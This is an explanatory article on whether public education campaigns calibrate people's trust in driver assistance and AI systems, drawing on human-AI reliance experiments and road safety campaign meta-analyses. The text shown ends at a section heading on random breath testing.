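# Do public education campaigns calibrate trust in automated systems?

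## Trust calibration, campaigns and how to tell whether one worked

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or relies on an automated system and how reliable that system is in a given situation. A driver who lets the car keep its distance on a clear motorway, but takes over in thick fog because the sensors work badly there, has well-calibrated trust. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong trusts it too much.

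A public education campaign is an organised effort to inform or persuade a population over a set period and through chosen channels. Governments, motoring clubs and technology companies run such campaigns to teach people how far to trust driver assistance and artificial intelligence (AI). Remembering a campaign, approving of it or becoming warier does not show that the teaching worked, because people may do all three and still follow the system when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Road safety has the longest record of evaluated campaigns, enough for researchers to pool the results, though most of those campaigns had an easier task.

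Trusting automation too much or too little can cause harm. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, gives examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to step in while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that an automatic navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied lay people using an AI tool that rates skin lesions. Someone who trusts such a tool too much might leave a melanoma alone because the tool rated it harmless, while someone who trusts it too little might ignore a correct alarm.

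Driver assistance (ADAS) covers car systems that steer, brake or keep distance while the driver must keep supervising. Adaptive cruise control holds a steady gap to the vehicle ahead, but its sensors have limits and the driver sometimes has to take back control. AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, and being able to use and judge them. According to *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (2026), the aim is to discern where AI support is appropriate, rather than to embrace or reject it everywhere.

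### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, so a driver who leaves the steering to lane-keeping is relying on it, whatever the driver thinks of it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that researchers measure trust through interviews and questionnaires, such as a widely used 12-item scale, but can observe reliance directly.

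Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A person may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview and think-aloud study, students distrusted AI for its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily, partly because they faced social barriers to asking a human expert. A campaign that lowered these students' trust further might not change their reliance. People disposed to trust automation are not reliably more careless with it, either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for people with low scores.

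The older terms for failures of reliance are misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse of automation, which commonly results from false alarms. They use a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effects on the people left in charge. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so some bad reliance begins in the design, which a campaign aimed at users cannot change.

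Experiments with AI advice measure misuse as over-reliance, the share of a system's wrong outputs that people accept, and disuse as under-reliance, the share of its correct outputs that people reject. Discrimination is the ability to tell the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones, as opposed to trusting everything more or less. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) base appropriate reliance on discrimination. The person must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference.

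Lee and See explain calibration with a graph that plots a person's trust against the system's capability. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal. Above it lies overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it distrust, which can lead to disuse. Because a person may be near the diagonal on average and still judge badly from case to case, Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability; when it is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function, such as a car's braking as distinct from its steering, or to a particular moment. Later writers tend to include specificity in calibration itself. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), for example, describes the ideal as a driver whose trust stays in line with the system's actual reliability in the current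 situation. It also criticizes some studies for still aiming for the most trust possible, whatever the technology.

### A worked example

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 75 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that rejecting a right answer leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong answer leads to a right one. The user then makes 80 right decisions by accepting 75 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones.

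Now a campaign tells this user, in general terms, that the system makes mistakes. The user grows warier of all the system's answers and accepts 64 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. A different campaign might teach the user what the system's wrong answers look like, so that the user still accepts 75 of the right answers but now accepts only 6 of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | d′ |
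|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any campaign | 75 | 15 | 80 | 75% | 6% | 0.86 |
| After a general warning | 64 | 10 | 74 | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| After a lesson in discrimination | 75 | 6 | 89 | 30% | 6% | 2.06 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart from how readily that person says yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who take advice from AI. The share of correct advice that a person accepts is the hit rate, the share of incorrect advice accepted is the false alarm rate, and

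d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0 and one of 84% gives about 1. Before the campaign the hit rate is 75/80 and the false alarm rate 15/20, so d′ = 1.53 − 0.67 = 0.86. After the warning the sum is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84, which for practical purposes is the same number. Over-reliance fell by a third, a result that most campaigners would be glad to report, yet the user tells right from wrong no better than before.

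The warning changed only the user's response bias, the general leaning towards yes or no, which moved from −1.10 to −0.42. The same theory defines this bias as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. A user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would make 80 good decisions, as many as the unwarned user and more than the warned user.

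How bad this is depends on what we assume happens after the user rejects an answer. If the user looks up every rejected answer and always finds the truth, only accepted wrong answers lead to bad decisions. Good decisions then rise from 85 before the campaign to 90 after the warning and 94 after the lesson. Under this assumption the warning helps, but it raises look-ups from 10 to 26, while the lesson raises them to 19.

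Whether the warning helps also depends on the stakes. Under the original assumption, suppose accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The warning prevents 5 errors of the first kind and adds 11 of the second, so it reduces total harm when k exceeds 2.2. That is easily true for a drug dose but probably not for a film recommendation. The lesson is better than the warning at any value of k because it leaves fewer errors of both kinds.

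If the user's acceptance rates stay fixed, the warning raises the number of good decisions only when less than about 65% of the system's answers are right. A blunt warning that was sound advice about a poor system can therefore become bad advice about a more reliable successor.

### Which mistake people make more

The user in the worked example over-relies far more than they under-rely, but real users often show the opposite pattern. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people first disagreed with correct advice, they switched to it in only 34% of cases. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80%. In the formula, these two pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a bias of about +0.6,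 which means people distinguished weakly between good and bad advice and leaned towards rejecting it. These figures are not directly comparable with the table above, because Berger and colleagues count only cases of initial disagreement and the table includes every answer.

One of Berger and colleagues' datasets shows how a general warning could make people's judgments less accurate. Participants had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. According to the analysis, participants would have done better simply by accepting more of the AI's advice, even if they got no better at telling good advice from bad.

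In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams could consult two AI systems. They passed up correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it was available, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both average rates are low, but under-reliance was the more common error. Reliance also varied by team, with at least one strong team relying on the AI too little and at least one weak team relying on it too much.

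### The chain of outcomes

An evaluator can judge a campaign at any of several points between the broadcast and the crash. Take an imaginary campaign by a motoring club which explains that lane-keeping can fail where road markings have worn away. Its outcomes form a chain:

- exposure: how many drivers came across the campaign
- recall: how many remember it some weeks later
- knowledge: how many know that worn markings can defeat the system
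- attitude: how many trust lane-keeping less on such roads
- intention: how many plan to steer for themselves there
- reliance: how many do so
- harm: whether fewer cars leave their lane and hit something

The middle of the chain comes from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, whose framework Lee and See adopt. In this framework, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Factors other than the campaign also affect every step, so a gain at one step may not lead to a gain at the next.

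Drivers forget what they have learned about a system's limitations if they never encounter them on the road. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study in which 15 drivers read the owner's manual section on adaptive cruise control and then drove a set route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. Limitations they had read about but never encountered disappeared from their mental models of the system. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that one round of instruction may not have a lasting effect on drivers' knowledge of rare failures, which are what a campaign most needs people to remember.

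A campaign can change people's attitudes without improving their decisions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on people who look for health information with chatbots, messages about the risks lowered general trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Overall, participants did not become more confident about when to rely on the chatbot. Only those who already scored high on AI literacy gained confidence, while those with low scores lost more trust. Even a confident participant could be wrong about when to rely on the chatbot.

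Changing how people use an automated system may not make their answers more accurate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept incorrect answers even though the major chatbots already carry warnings about mistakes. They gave 192 people hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and showed some participants how uncertain the chatbot was. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the chatbot more, while marking it at each step of the reasoning made them check outside sources less. No version reliably improved accuracy, which the researchers say may be because the questions were so hard.

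People who mean to drive safely often do not, and road safety has a large literature on this gap between intention and action. Harm, the final outcome, is what everyone cares about and is the hardest to attribute. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that the US road safety regulator has opened 46 special investigations in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology, and that at least one person died in more than a dozen of them. These should not all be read as cases of over-trust. In the fatal Texas crash that prompted the article, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. That death was not a failure of calibration, so no campaign about trust could have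 prevented it by improving calibration.

The usable evidence on calibration therefore comes mainly from measures of reliance, and only where the evaluator knows which outputs were right. Many common measures fall short of this. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not separate agreement with correct advice from agreement with errors. In the worked example, agreement drops from 90 answers to 74 after the warning and to 81 after the lesson, so on this measure the two campaigns look alike, and the warning looks stronger although it was the worse one. Final accuracy, the most common measure, does reflect the difference, but it does not show whether the errors came from accepting too much advice or rejecting too much.

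In 20 of the 22 experiments, people also give their own answer before they see the advice, because someone who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on it. A simple count of accepted answers, like the one in the table, mixes such coincidences with real reliance. Trust ratings have a similar weakness if people give them only once for the whole system. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK rate their trust for each of 15 skin lesions as well as overall. Telling people about the model's limitations beforehand reliably affected calibration only in the case-by-case ratings.

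### One direction, or two

The advice to wear a seat belt is right for every driver on every trip, so a campaign succeeds if it raises average belt use. Roadside observers can count belts without knowing anything about the journey. The same holds for advice against drinking and driving or speeding, which is why a single number can measure the effect of such campaigns.

Calibration asks people to trust more in some cases and less in others, so their average trust may not change when a campaign succeeds. A user of the same system might accept 80 of its 100 answers more or less at random, 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. This 80% acceptance rate matches the system's 80% reliability, yet d′ is zero and only 68 decisions are good. After an excellent lesson, the user accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The total is still 80, but 92 decisions are now good. An evaluator who measured only how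 much people rely on the system, or how much they say they trust it, would report that the lesson had no effect.

Calibrating trust across a whole population is harder because some people start with too little trust and others with too much. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a pattern across studies in which novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. A poster urging caution would suit the heavy users but push novices further toward rejecting AI.

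Some goals for automation campaigns, however, are as one-directional as seat-belt use. "Keep watching the road while driver assistance is on" applies on every trip, so a campaign with that message can borrow more or less directly from road safety. Deciding whether to switch the system on in heavy rain, or on a road with worn markings, is harder because drivers must judge when to rely on it. With chatbots, campaigners sometimes try to replace this harder kind of goal with the easier one by advising people to check every answer. That rule is simple to teach and protects anyone who would have accepted a wrong answer, but following it takes time. If a system is right 80 times in 100, four out of five checks will find no error, and the user still has to make them.

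## What meta-analyses of road safety campaigns found

Most road safety campaigns try to change outcomes in a single direction, so researchers can combine their results. One early attempt, the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Road Safety Mass Media Campaigns* (1993), covered 87 evaluated campaigns and found an average improvement of 7.56% over the pre-campaign level. That average mixes awareness, knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, so a campaign could raise it without changing behaviour. Later researchers analysed these outcomes separately. Their central estimate is that crashes fall by about 9%, but it pools campaigns with and without police enforcement.

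### How the pooling works

A meta-analysis is a statistical pooling of many studies of the same question into one weighted estimate. A detailed explanation for road safety comes from CAST (Campaigns and Awareness-raising Strategies in Traffic Safety), a project that the European Commission funded from 2006 to 2009 to help campaigners design and evaluate their work. Adamos, Ausserer and colleagues (2009), in *A theoretical approach to assess road safety campaigns*, work through one result. There were 356 crashes in the campaign area before the campaign and 1,242 after it, mainly because the second counting period was longer. In a control area, crashes over the same two periods rose from 350 to 1,109. The odds ratio compares the two rises:

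(1,242 / 356) ÷ (1,109 / 350) = 3.489 ÷ 3.169 = 1.101

A ratio of 1 would mean that crashes changed by the same proportion in both areas. Here crashes ended up 10.1% higher than expected from the change in the control area. The counts come from an evaluation of police speed checks by mobile radar. CAST's definition of a campaign was broad enough to include this study, covering organised communication through media, often alongside enforcement, education or new laws.

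The researchers then take the natural logarithm of the ratio, here 0.096. Logarithms put falls and rises on the same footing. A halving becomes −0.69 and a doubling +0.69, which average to zero, whereas −50% and +100% average to a spurious rise of 25%. Each result also gets a weight, which grows with the number of crashes behind it:

weight = 1 / (1/356 + 1/1,242 + 1/350 + 1/1,109) = 135.6

The standard error of the logarithm is the square root of 1/135.6, or about 0.086. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a 7% fall to a 30% rise, so this study alone is inconclusive. Its smallest counts limit its precision most. Even if the evaluators had kept counting indefinitely after the campaign, the weight would have risen only to about 176, because the two earlier counts would have been just as uncertain.

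To pool the results, the researchers multiply each logarithm by its weight, add up the products, divide by the sum of the weights and convert the answer back into a percentage. Daniels and De Dobbeleer (2016), in *Efficient and integrated approach of road safety awareness raising campaigns*, explain the need for weights with two example campaigns, one in which crashes drop from 1,000 to 900 and another in which they drop from 10 to 5. The plain average of −10% and −50% is −30%. Under the CAST formula, the first campaign weighs about 142 times as much as the second, so the pooled effect is −10.4%.

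The weight reflects how much data a study has and does not measure the quality of its design. If a study has no control area, the two control terms drop out of the formula, which would give the weaker design more weight. CAST's researchers correct for this by doubling the remaining terms. With that correction, the radar study would have had a weight of 138 without its control area, almost the same as with it. A study without a control area therefore counts about as much as one with a control area, even though a campaign's effect cannot be separated from a general trend without one.

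Another problem is publication bias. Authors and editors tend to publish evaluations of campaigns that worked, so the available results lean towards success. If no results were missing, a plot of each result's size against its weight would scatter evenly around the average, with small studies spreading furthest. The CAST crash data had fewer small, unfavourable results than an even scatter would have.

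Trim-and-fill is a method for estimating how many results are missing. Take seven results and rank them by their distance from the pooled average, from 1 for the nearest to 7 for the furthest. Suppose that ranks 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 lie on the favourable side and ranks 1 and 3 on the other. One estimator, R, counts the unbroken run on one side from the top (7, 6, 5, 4) and subtracts one, which gives three missing results. The other, L, uses the number of results, n, and the sum of the ranks on the heavier side, T:

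L = (4T − n(n + 1)) / (2n − 1) = (4 × 24 − 56) / 13 ≈ 3

In a symmetrical set, T would be 14 and L would be zero. The researchers then copy the most extreme favourable results, flip the copies to the other side and pool all the results again. For the CAST crash data, R was zero but L suggested that some results were missing, and the researchers used the larger estimate.

The method assumes that missing studies explain the lopsided plot. But small campaigns may really work better, in which case the correction removes a true effect. It can also produce implausible results. Some seat-belt campaigns began where hardly anyone wore a belt and reported very large relative gains, and their mirror images would be 30-fold falls in belt use.

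The last choice is between a fixed-effects and a random-effects model. A fixed-effects model assumes that every campaign has the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary with the campaign, the place and the method of evaluation. It adds the variance between campaigns to each study's own variance before calculating the weights, so the largest studies dominate less. If that extra variance were 0.02, the radar study's weight would fall from 136 to 37, and a study with ten times as many crashes would weigh only 1.3 times as much as the radar study. The confidence interval also widens. Cochran's Q test showed that the CAST crash results varied more than chance would explain, so the researchers chose a random-effects model.

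### The effect on crashes

CAST had 119 results on crashes. The two models, with and without the correction for missing results, give four estimates of the average change.

| | No correction | After trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | −11% (−12 to −10) | −9% (−11 to −8) |
| Random effects | −12% (−15 to −9) | −9% (−12 to −6) |

*Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents* (Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa, 2011) combined 119 results from 67 studies in 12 countries and found a 9% reduction in crashes, with a confidence interval of 6 to 12%. The researchers made this their main result because it was the most cautious of their estimates. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* (Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues, 2022), an overview of 35 systematic reviews, gives a narrower interval of 8 to 11%. That interval comes from the 2011 paper's fixed-effects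 model, which the Q test had ruled out.

Even the wider interval describes only the average effect across all campaigns. A particular campaign may do much better than 12% or have no effect.

The 9% figure has appeared repeatedly since a European project arrived at it in 1999, but these results are not independent confirmations. Of the 228 studies that CAST's researchers gathered, 144 came from earlier meta-analyses. Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa also wrote the CAST chapter on pooling, and their article has the same number of crash results as that chapter. The agreement does show that the figure holds up across different methods.

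*Effects of information campaigns on behaviour and road accidents* (Vaa, Assum and colleagues, 2004), one of those earlier analyses, had a stricter entry rule and included only evaluations with a control or comparison group. It used 86 results from 30 studies, to which trim-and-fill added 13. Crashes were 8.9% lower during the campaigns (CI 4.6 to 12.7), so the average reduction does not seem to depend on including uncontrolled studies. The reduction after campaigns ended was larger, at 14.8%, but this estimate comes from only 14 results and its interval runs from 0.5 to 23%. This is weak evidence that campaigns keep working after they end, and even weaker evidence that they work better then.

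### Campaigns alone and campaigns with enforcement

Vaa and colleagues also split the results by what accompanied the publicity, and the average then comes apart.

| Type of campaign | Change in crashes | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign alone | +0.9% | −8.6 to +11.7 |
| With police enforcement | −12.7% | −18.9 to −6.2 |
| With enforcement and education | −14.2% | −22.0 to −4.9 |
| Local, personally directed | −39.3% | −56.0 to −17.4 |

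Mass media publicity alone had practically no effect on crashes, although the interval is wide enough to include a fall of up to 8.6%. Based on the intervals in the first two rows of the table, crashes fell by about 13% more with enforcement than without (range roughly 2 to 24%), a difference too large to put down to chance.

That comparison covers different campaigns, in different countries and on different subjects, and no one assigned enforcement at random. The table also has no row for enforcement without publicity. Hoekstra and Wegman (2011), in *Improving the effectiveness of road safety campaigns*, point out that evaluators often cannot tell whether a result came from the campaign, the accompanying measures alone, or the two combined. Adding education to enforcement made no significant difference.

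The local campaigns reached people through personal contact, such as conversations and letters addressed to them by name. A 39% reduction would be remarkable, but Vaa and colleagues warn that it comes from rather few results, and its interval is the widest of the four. Even the low end of that interval, 17%, is a larger reduction than the estimate for campaigns combined with police enforcement. This makes the local campaigns the most interesting row in the table for anyone who can't use police enforcement, though their estimate is also the most likely to shrink with more data.

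### From recall to behaviour

CAST also pooled 437 results from 182 usable studies on outcomes that come before any change in crashes. The percentages are relative changes, so a rise in seat belt use from 40% to 50% of drivers counts as +25%.

| Outcome | Change | 95% CI | Mostly measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the campaign | +120% | +30 to about +270 | self-report |
| Correct knowledge | +44% | −10 to +132 | self-report |
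| Comprehension of risk | +16% | +4 to +30 | self-report |
| Favourable attitude | +5% | 0 to +11 | self-report |
| Drink-driving | −17% | −46 to +28 | self-report |
| Speeding | −16% | −25 to −6 | observation |
| Seat-belt use | +25% | +18 to +31 | observation |
| Yielding to pedestrians | +37% | +14 to +65 | observation |
| Crashes | −9% | −12 to −6 | crash records |

Recall rose most, as expected of the outcome most directly tied to the broadcast. The changes in knowledge, attitudes and drink-driving were not statistically significant, but for different reasons. The studies disagree too much to show whether knowledge improved a great deal or not at all. The estimated change in attitudes is small and fairly precise. It is at most 11%, compared with a rise of at least 18% in belt use.

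The rows come from different campaigns, so the table does not show how one typical campaign progressed. Belt campaigns supplied 118 of the 133 results on belt use but only 5 of the 119 on crashes, which is reasonable because a belt protects people in a crash but does not prevent one. Campaigns about drink-driving and speeding supplied 70 of the crash results. CAST therefore cannot show whether the campaigns that people remembered best also made them drive more safely.

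One campaign suggests that making people more aware of a message need not change their behavior. Before the Labor Day holiday in 2006, the United States spent about $10 million on advertisements warning drunk drivers that the police would arrest them, and the police set up checkpoints and extra patrols. *Are Traffic Announcements Really Effective?*, a review of 27 articles by Faus, Alonso and colleagues (2021), reports the results of telephone surveys. More people knew about the crackdown and slightly more thought an arrest likely, but they did not report driving after drinking any less. There were 17,602 alcohol-related deaths that year, compared with 17,590 the year before.

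The row on risk comprehension is probably the closest parallel to campaigns about automation. It records the share of people who correctly understand a danger, much as a motoring club might ask whether drivers know that worn road markings stop lane-keeping from working. A 16% relative gain would raise that share from, say, 50% to 58%, which is a real but modest improvement. The row does not cover how those people then behaved on the road.

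### Controls, dates and places

Only 192 of the 437 CAST results had a control group. The other 245 compare the same place before and after a campaign, so they also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. In one of CAST's own evaluations, Slovenian researchers found small improvements in drivers' intentions and self-reported speed after an anti-speeding campaign, but a new law had raised speeding fines while the campaign was running, and they could not tell which was responsible. In the Campania region of Italy, all 20 municipalities in one study received a publicity campaign, so it had no control group for the publicity. In the 8 municipalities that did not also have an intensive education programme, non-fatal road injuries fell from 1.1 to 0.7 per 1,000 people in five years, but Faus and colleagues report that the fall presumably reflects a general downward trend.

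Most of the evidence is also old. Of the 437 results, 213 date from the 1980s and only 74 from after 1999. By country, 175 come from the United States, 82 from Australia and 70 from Sweden. The country matters most for the seat-belt figure, because 104 of the 149 results from belt campaigns are American. Hoekstra and Wegman note that the more common a behaviour already is, the less a campaign can add to it. Where 90% of drivers already wear a belt, a 25% relative increase is impossible because it would take belt use above 100%.

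Hoekstra and Wegman complain that only a fraction of road safety campaigns are ever formally evaluated. Trim-and-fill tries to account for results that evaluators obtained but did not publish, but it cannot account for campaigns that nobody evaluated. If the organisations that pay for a proper evaluation also tend to run better campaigns, the 9% overstates what an ordinary campaign achieves. Hoekstra and Wegman also caution against averaging results for behaviours as different as speeding and drink-driving, since what works on one may fail on the other.

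CAST's *Publishable Final Activity Report* (2009) concludes that "not only do road safety campaigns work, but they work well". The claim that they work is fair if "campaign" includes the police checks that often accompanied the publicity, as they did in 202 of the results. The evidence does not support that claim for publicity alone, and the first row of Vaa and colleagues' table points the other way.

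### The dispute over drink-driving campaigns

Campaigns seem to work best against drink-driving. Vaa and colleagues estimated from 33 results that these campaigns reduced crashes by 14.4%. Elder and colleagues (2004) reviewed eight studies and found a median fall of 13% in alcohol-related crashes, with the middle half of the results between 6 and 14%.

Yadav and Kobayashi (2015), in *Effectiveness of mass media campaigns for reducing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes*, updated that review and reached a less certain conclusion. They found 19 studies. In the eight that isolated the media campaign's effect and whose quality they could assess, the median change was −15.1% (range −28.8% to 0). In the nine that did not separate the campaign's effect from enforcement, it was −8.6% (range −36.4% to +14.6%). Pooling seven studies gave a relative risk of 1.00 (CI 0.94 to 1.06), which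 means no effect.

The two medians do not really measure the same thing as Vaa and colleagues' result, though they appear to reverse it, with publicity doing better alone than combined with enforcement. Yadav and Kobayashi counted a media effect as isolated if enforcement had not increased or if the evaluators had used a statistical model to subtract its contribution. Three of the eight studies, one from the Australian state of Victoria and two from New Zealand, took place while the police were testing drivers' breath on a large scale. These three estimate what advertisements add where drivers already expect a breath test, not what they achieve where nobody is checking.

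Some of the eight are harder to dismiss. Campaigns in Wichita, north-eastern Tennessee and Pueblo, Colorado, ran without extra enforcement, and measures of serious or night-time crashes fell by 18 to 29% relative to comparison areas. Three American campaigns are limited evidence, but they are a reason to doubt that the +0.9% for "campaign alone" applies to every campaign.

A median counts every study equally, regardless of size or quality, and the results here are not all in the same units. For the Campania study, Yadav and Kobayashi entered a change of −0.04%, which is the fall in injuries as a share of the whole population. The relative change is about −36%. The worst result in the enforcement group, +14.6%, comes from Bangkok hospitals, where the proportion of drivers over the alcohol limit among the injured rose by 14.6 percentage points, from 30.0% to 44.6%. That study had no figures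 from before the campaign began.

The pooled estimate of 1.00 also has problems. To make the seven studies comparable, Yadav and Kobayashi converted each result into a ratio, such as alcohol-related crashes as a share of all crashes. In two studies, the denominator was also limited to alcohol-related events. For the Maryland study, the ratio was fatal alcohol-related crashes as a share of all alcohol-related crashes. If a campaign had cut both by a third, this ratio would not have changed, and the study would have counted as showing no effect. Three of the seven studies also included enforcement, so the pooled estimate does not isolate the effect of media campaigns. Yadav and Kobayashi attribute the null result to differences between the studies and conclude that they cannot say whether media campaigns reduce crashes, which is more defensible than concluding that the campaigns have no effect.

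Fisa and colleagues graded the methods of these reviews with a standard 16-item checklist. They rated the review by Phillips and colleagues as moderate, and those by Elder and colleagues and by Yadav and Kobayashi as critically low. The grades cover how the reviewers searched for, selected and judged studies, not the quality of the studies themselves. Yadav and Kobayashi could assess 17 of their studies and rated four of them as good.

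### Other reviews, and trials of driver education

Reviewers who did not pool the numbers have mostly reached similar conclusions. The European SafetyCube project sorted road safety measures into four grades, from effective to counterproductive. Theofilatos, Dragomanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Identification and Safety Effects of Road User Related Measures*, placed campaigns in general in the second grade, "probably effective", along with campaigns on speeding and on drink-driving. Among campaigns, only those on seat belts reached the top grade, which also includes police enforcement and breath testing. Faus and colleagues conclude that advertisements have some effect alone and considerably more when legislation or education accompanies them. The 27 articles they reviewed include studies from outside the rich countries that dominate the meta-analyses. In Karachi, Pakistan, more drivers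 gave way to ambulances during and after a media campaign, but the gains from another Pakistani campaign, to enforce helmet use, were temporary.

Hardly any of this evidence is experimental. Driving courses, a related kind of teaching, have been tested in randomised trials, and Fisa and colleagues summarise the reviews of those trials. A review of 24 trials found no evidence that further education for licensed drivers prevents crashes or injuries. Three trials of driver education in schools did not show fewer crashes among teenagers either, and because the courses led pupils to get their licences earlier, they may even have put more young drivers at risk. Retraining for older drivers is the exception, as trials have found fewer crashes among those who took the course. A course lasts longer than an advertisement and has the learner's attention, so these results are a reason not to assume that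 a campaign failed only because its message was too short.

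## Why enforcement matters, and when campaigns work without it

A driving course or television advertisement can help only if it gives drivers something they lack. For the most common offences, knowing better largely doesn't lead people to behave better, although Hoekstra and Wegman find that many road safety campaigns implicitly assume it does.

*Road policing for road safety* (2026), a manual for police forces from the World Health Organization's European office, describes how many drivers slow down when they see a speed camera or a police car and speed up again once they have passed it, which shows that they know they are speeding. The manual therefore separates errors from deliberate acts. A driver who looks both ways and fails to notice a motorcyclist has made an error, and no penalty will prevent the next one. Speeding, drink-driving and not wearing a seat belt are mostly choices, which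 policing can change.

### The gap between belief and behaviour

The manual cites the E-Survey of Road users' Attitudes (ESRA), which asked people in 2023 what they found acceptable and what they had done in the past 30 days. Only 4.2% found drink-driving acceptable, but 14.8% admitted to it. Similarly, 6.2% found speeding in built-up areas acceptable, but nearly 48% said they had done it.

These figures set an upper limit on what persuasion could achieve. Even if everyone who finds drink-driving acceptable had also done it, they would account for only 4.2 of the 14.8 percentage points, so at least 72% of those who admitted drink-driving did something they disapprove of. For speeding the share is at least 87%, so a campaign that changed the mind of everyone who approves of speeding would reach at most about one speeder in eight. The calculation assumes that people answered honestly and had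 the same act in mind when answering both questions.

WHO presents the figures as an example of the gap between intention and action, although the survey asked about approval rather than plans. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, people do say after seeing a campaign that they will behave differently, but even a fairly strong intention to change leads to at most a small or average change in behaviour.

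The manual lists several reasons why knowing about a danger changes people's behavior so little. Most drivers think they are better than average, so they may suppose that speed limits exist for worse drivers. They expect crashes to happen to other people, and each trip without one seems to confirm this. They value immediate pleasure more than avoiding later harm. Much of driving is also habit, so someone who never wears a seat belt may not be making a choice each time they drive.

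A police department in Quebec placed a wrecked car beside the road to make the danger vivid. *Evaluation of a Road Safety Awareness Campaign Deployed along the Roadside* reports radar measurements showing that drivers slowed by 0.6 km/h in a 70 km/h zone and by 0.3 km/h in a 50 km/h zone while the wreck was on display. In the 50 km/h zone, speeds fell by another 1.3 km/h after the display ended, so something other than the wreck may have been slowing the traffic. Vaa and colleagues describe a Swedish trial of speed cameras in which average speeds fell by 4 to 5 km/h on the two stretches of road where drivers were most aware of the cameras. The comparison is rough because the roads differ, but the cameras threatened drivers with a consequence they could expect that same day.

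### How deterrence works

Deterrence gives people a reason to comply without changing how dangerous they think the offence is. In economic terms, as Tay (2005) explains, it raises the expected cost of an offence. That cost is roughly the perceived chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. If a driver puts the chance of a €500 fine at 1 in 1,000 on each trip, the expected cost is 50 cents per trip. Doubling either the fine or the perceived chance would raise it to one euro. But if a driver feels certain of getting away with it, the expected cost is zero, however large the fine.

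According to WHO, penalties deter more effectively when drivers think they are likely to be caught and when punishment is certain, quick and severe enough to matter. The certainty of detection and punishment influences behaviour more than severity does. Heavy penalties for causing a crash therefore deter few people in advance, because most drivers think they will never cause one. The same fine also deters some drivers less than others. A rich driver may not notice it, which is why Finland ties speeding fines to income. Someone who already has many unpaid fines may ignore another, so the manual suggests demerit points for people who cannot pay.

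Enforcement deters in two ways. Specific deterrence works on offenders the police have caught and punished. General deterrence works on everyone who thinks the police might catch them, including people who have never encountered a patrol. General deterrence matters more for road safety because it reaches far more drivers.

Publicity works through the second mechanism. A checkpoint stops a limited number of cars in one evening, but a news report about it can make drivers who were nowhere near it think they are more likely to be tested. WHO even attributes the effect of campaigns that accompany policing to this greater fear of detection, which would mean that the useful message is about the police rather than the danger.

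### Random breath testing in Australia

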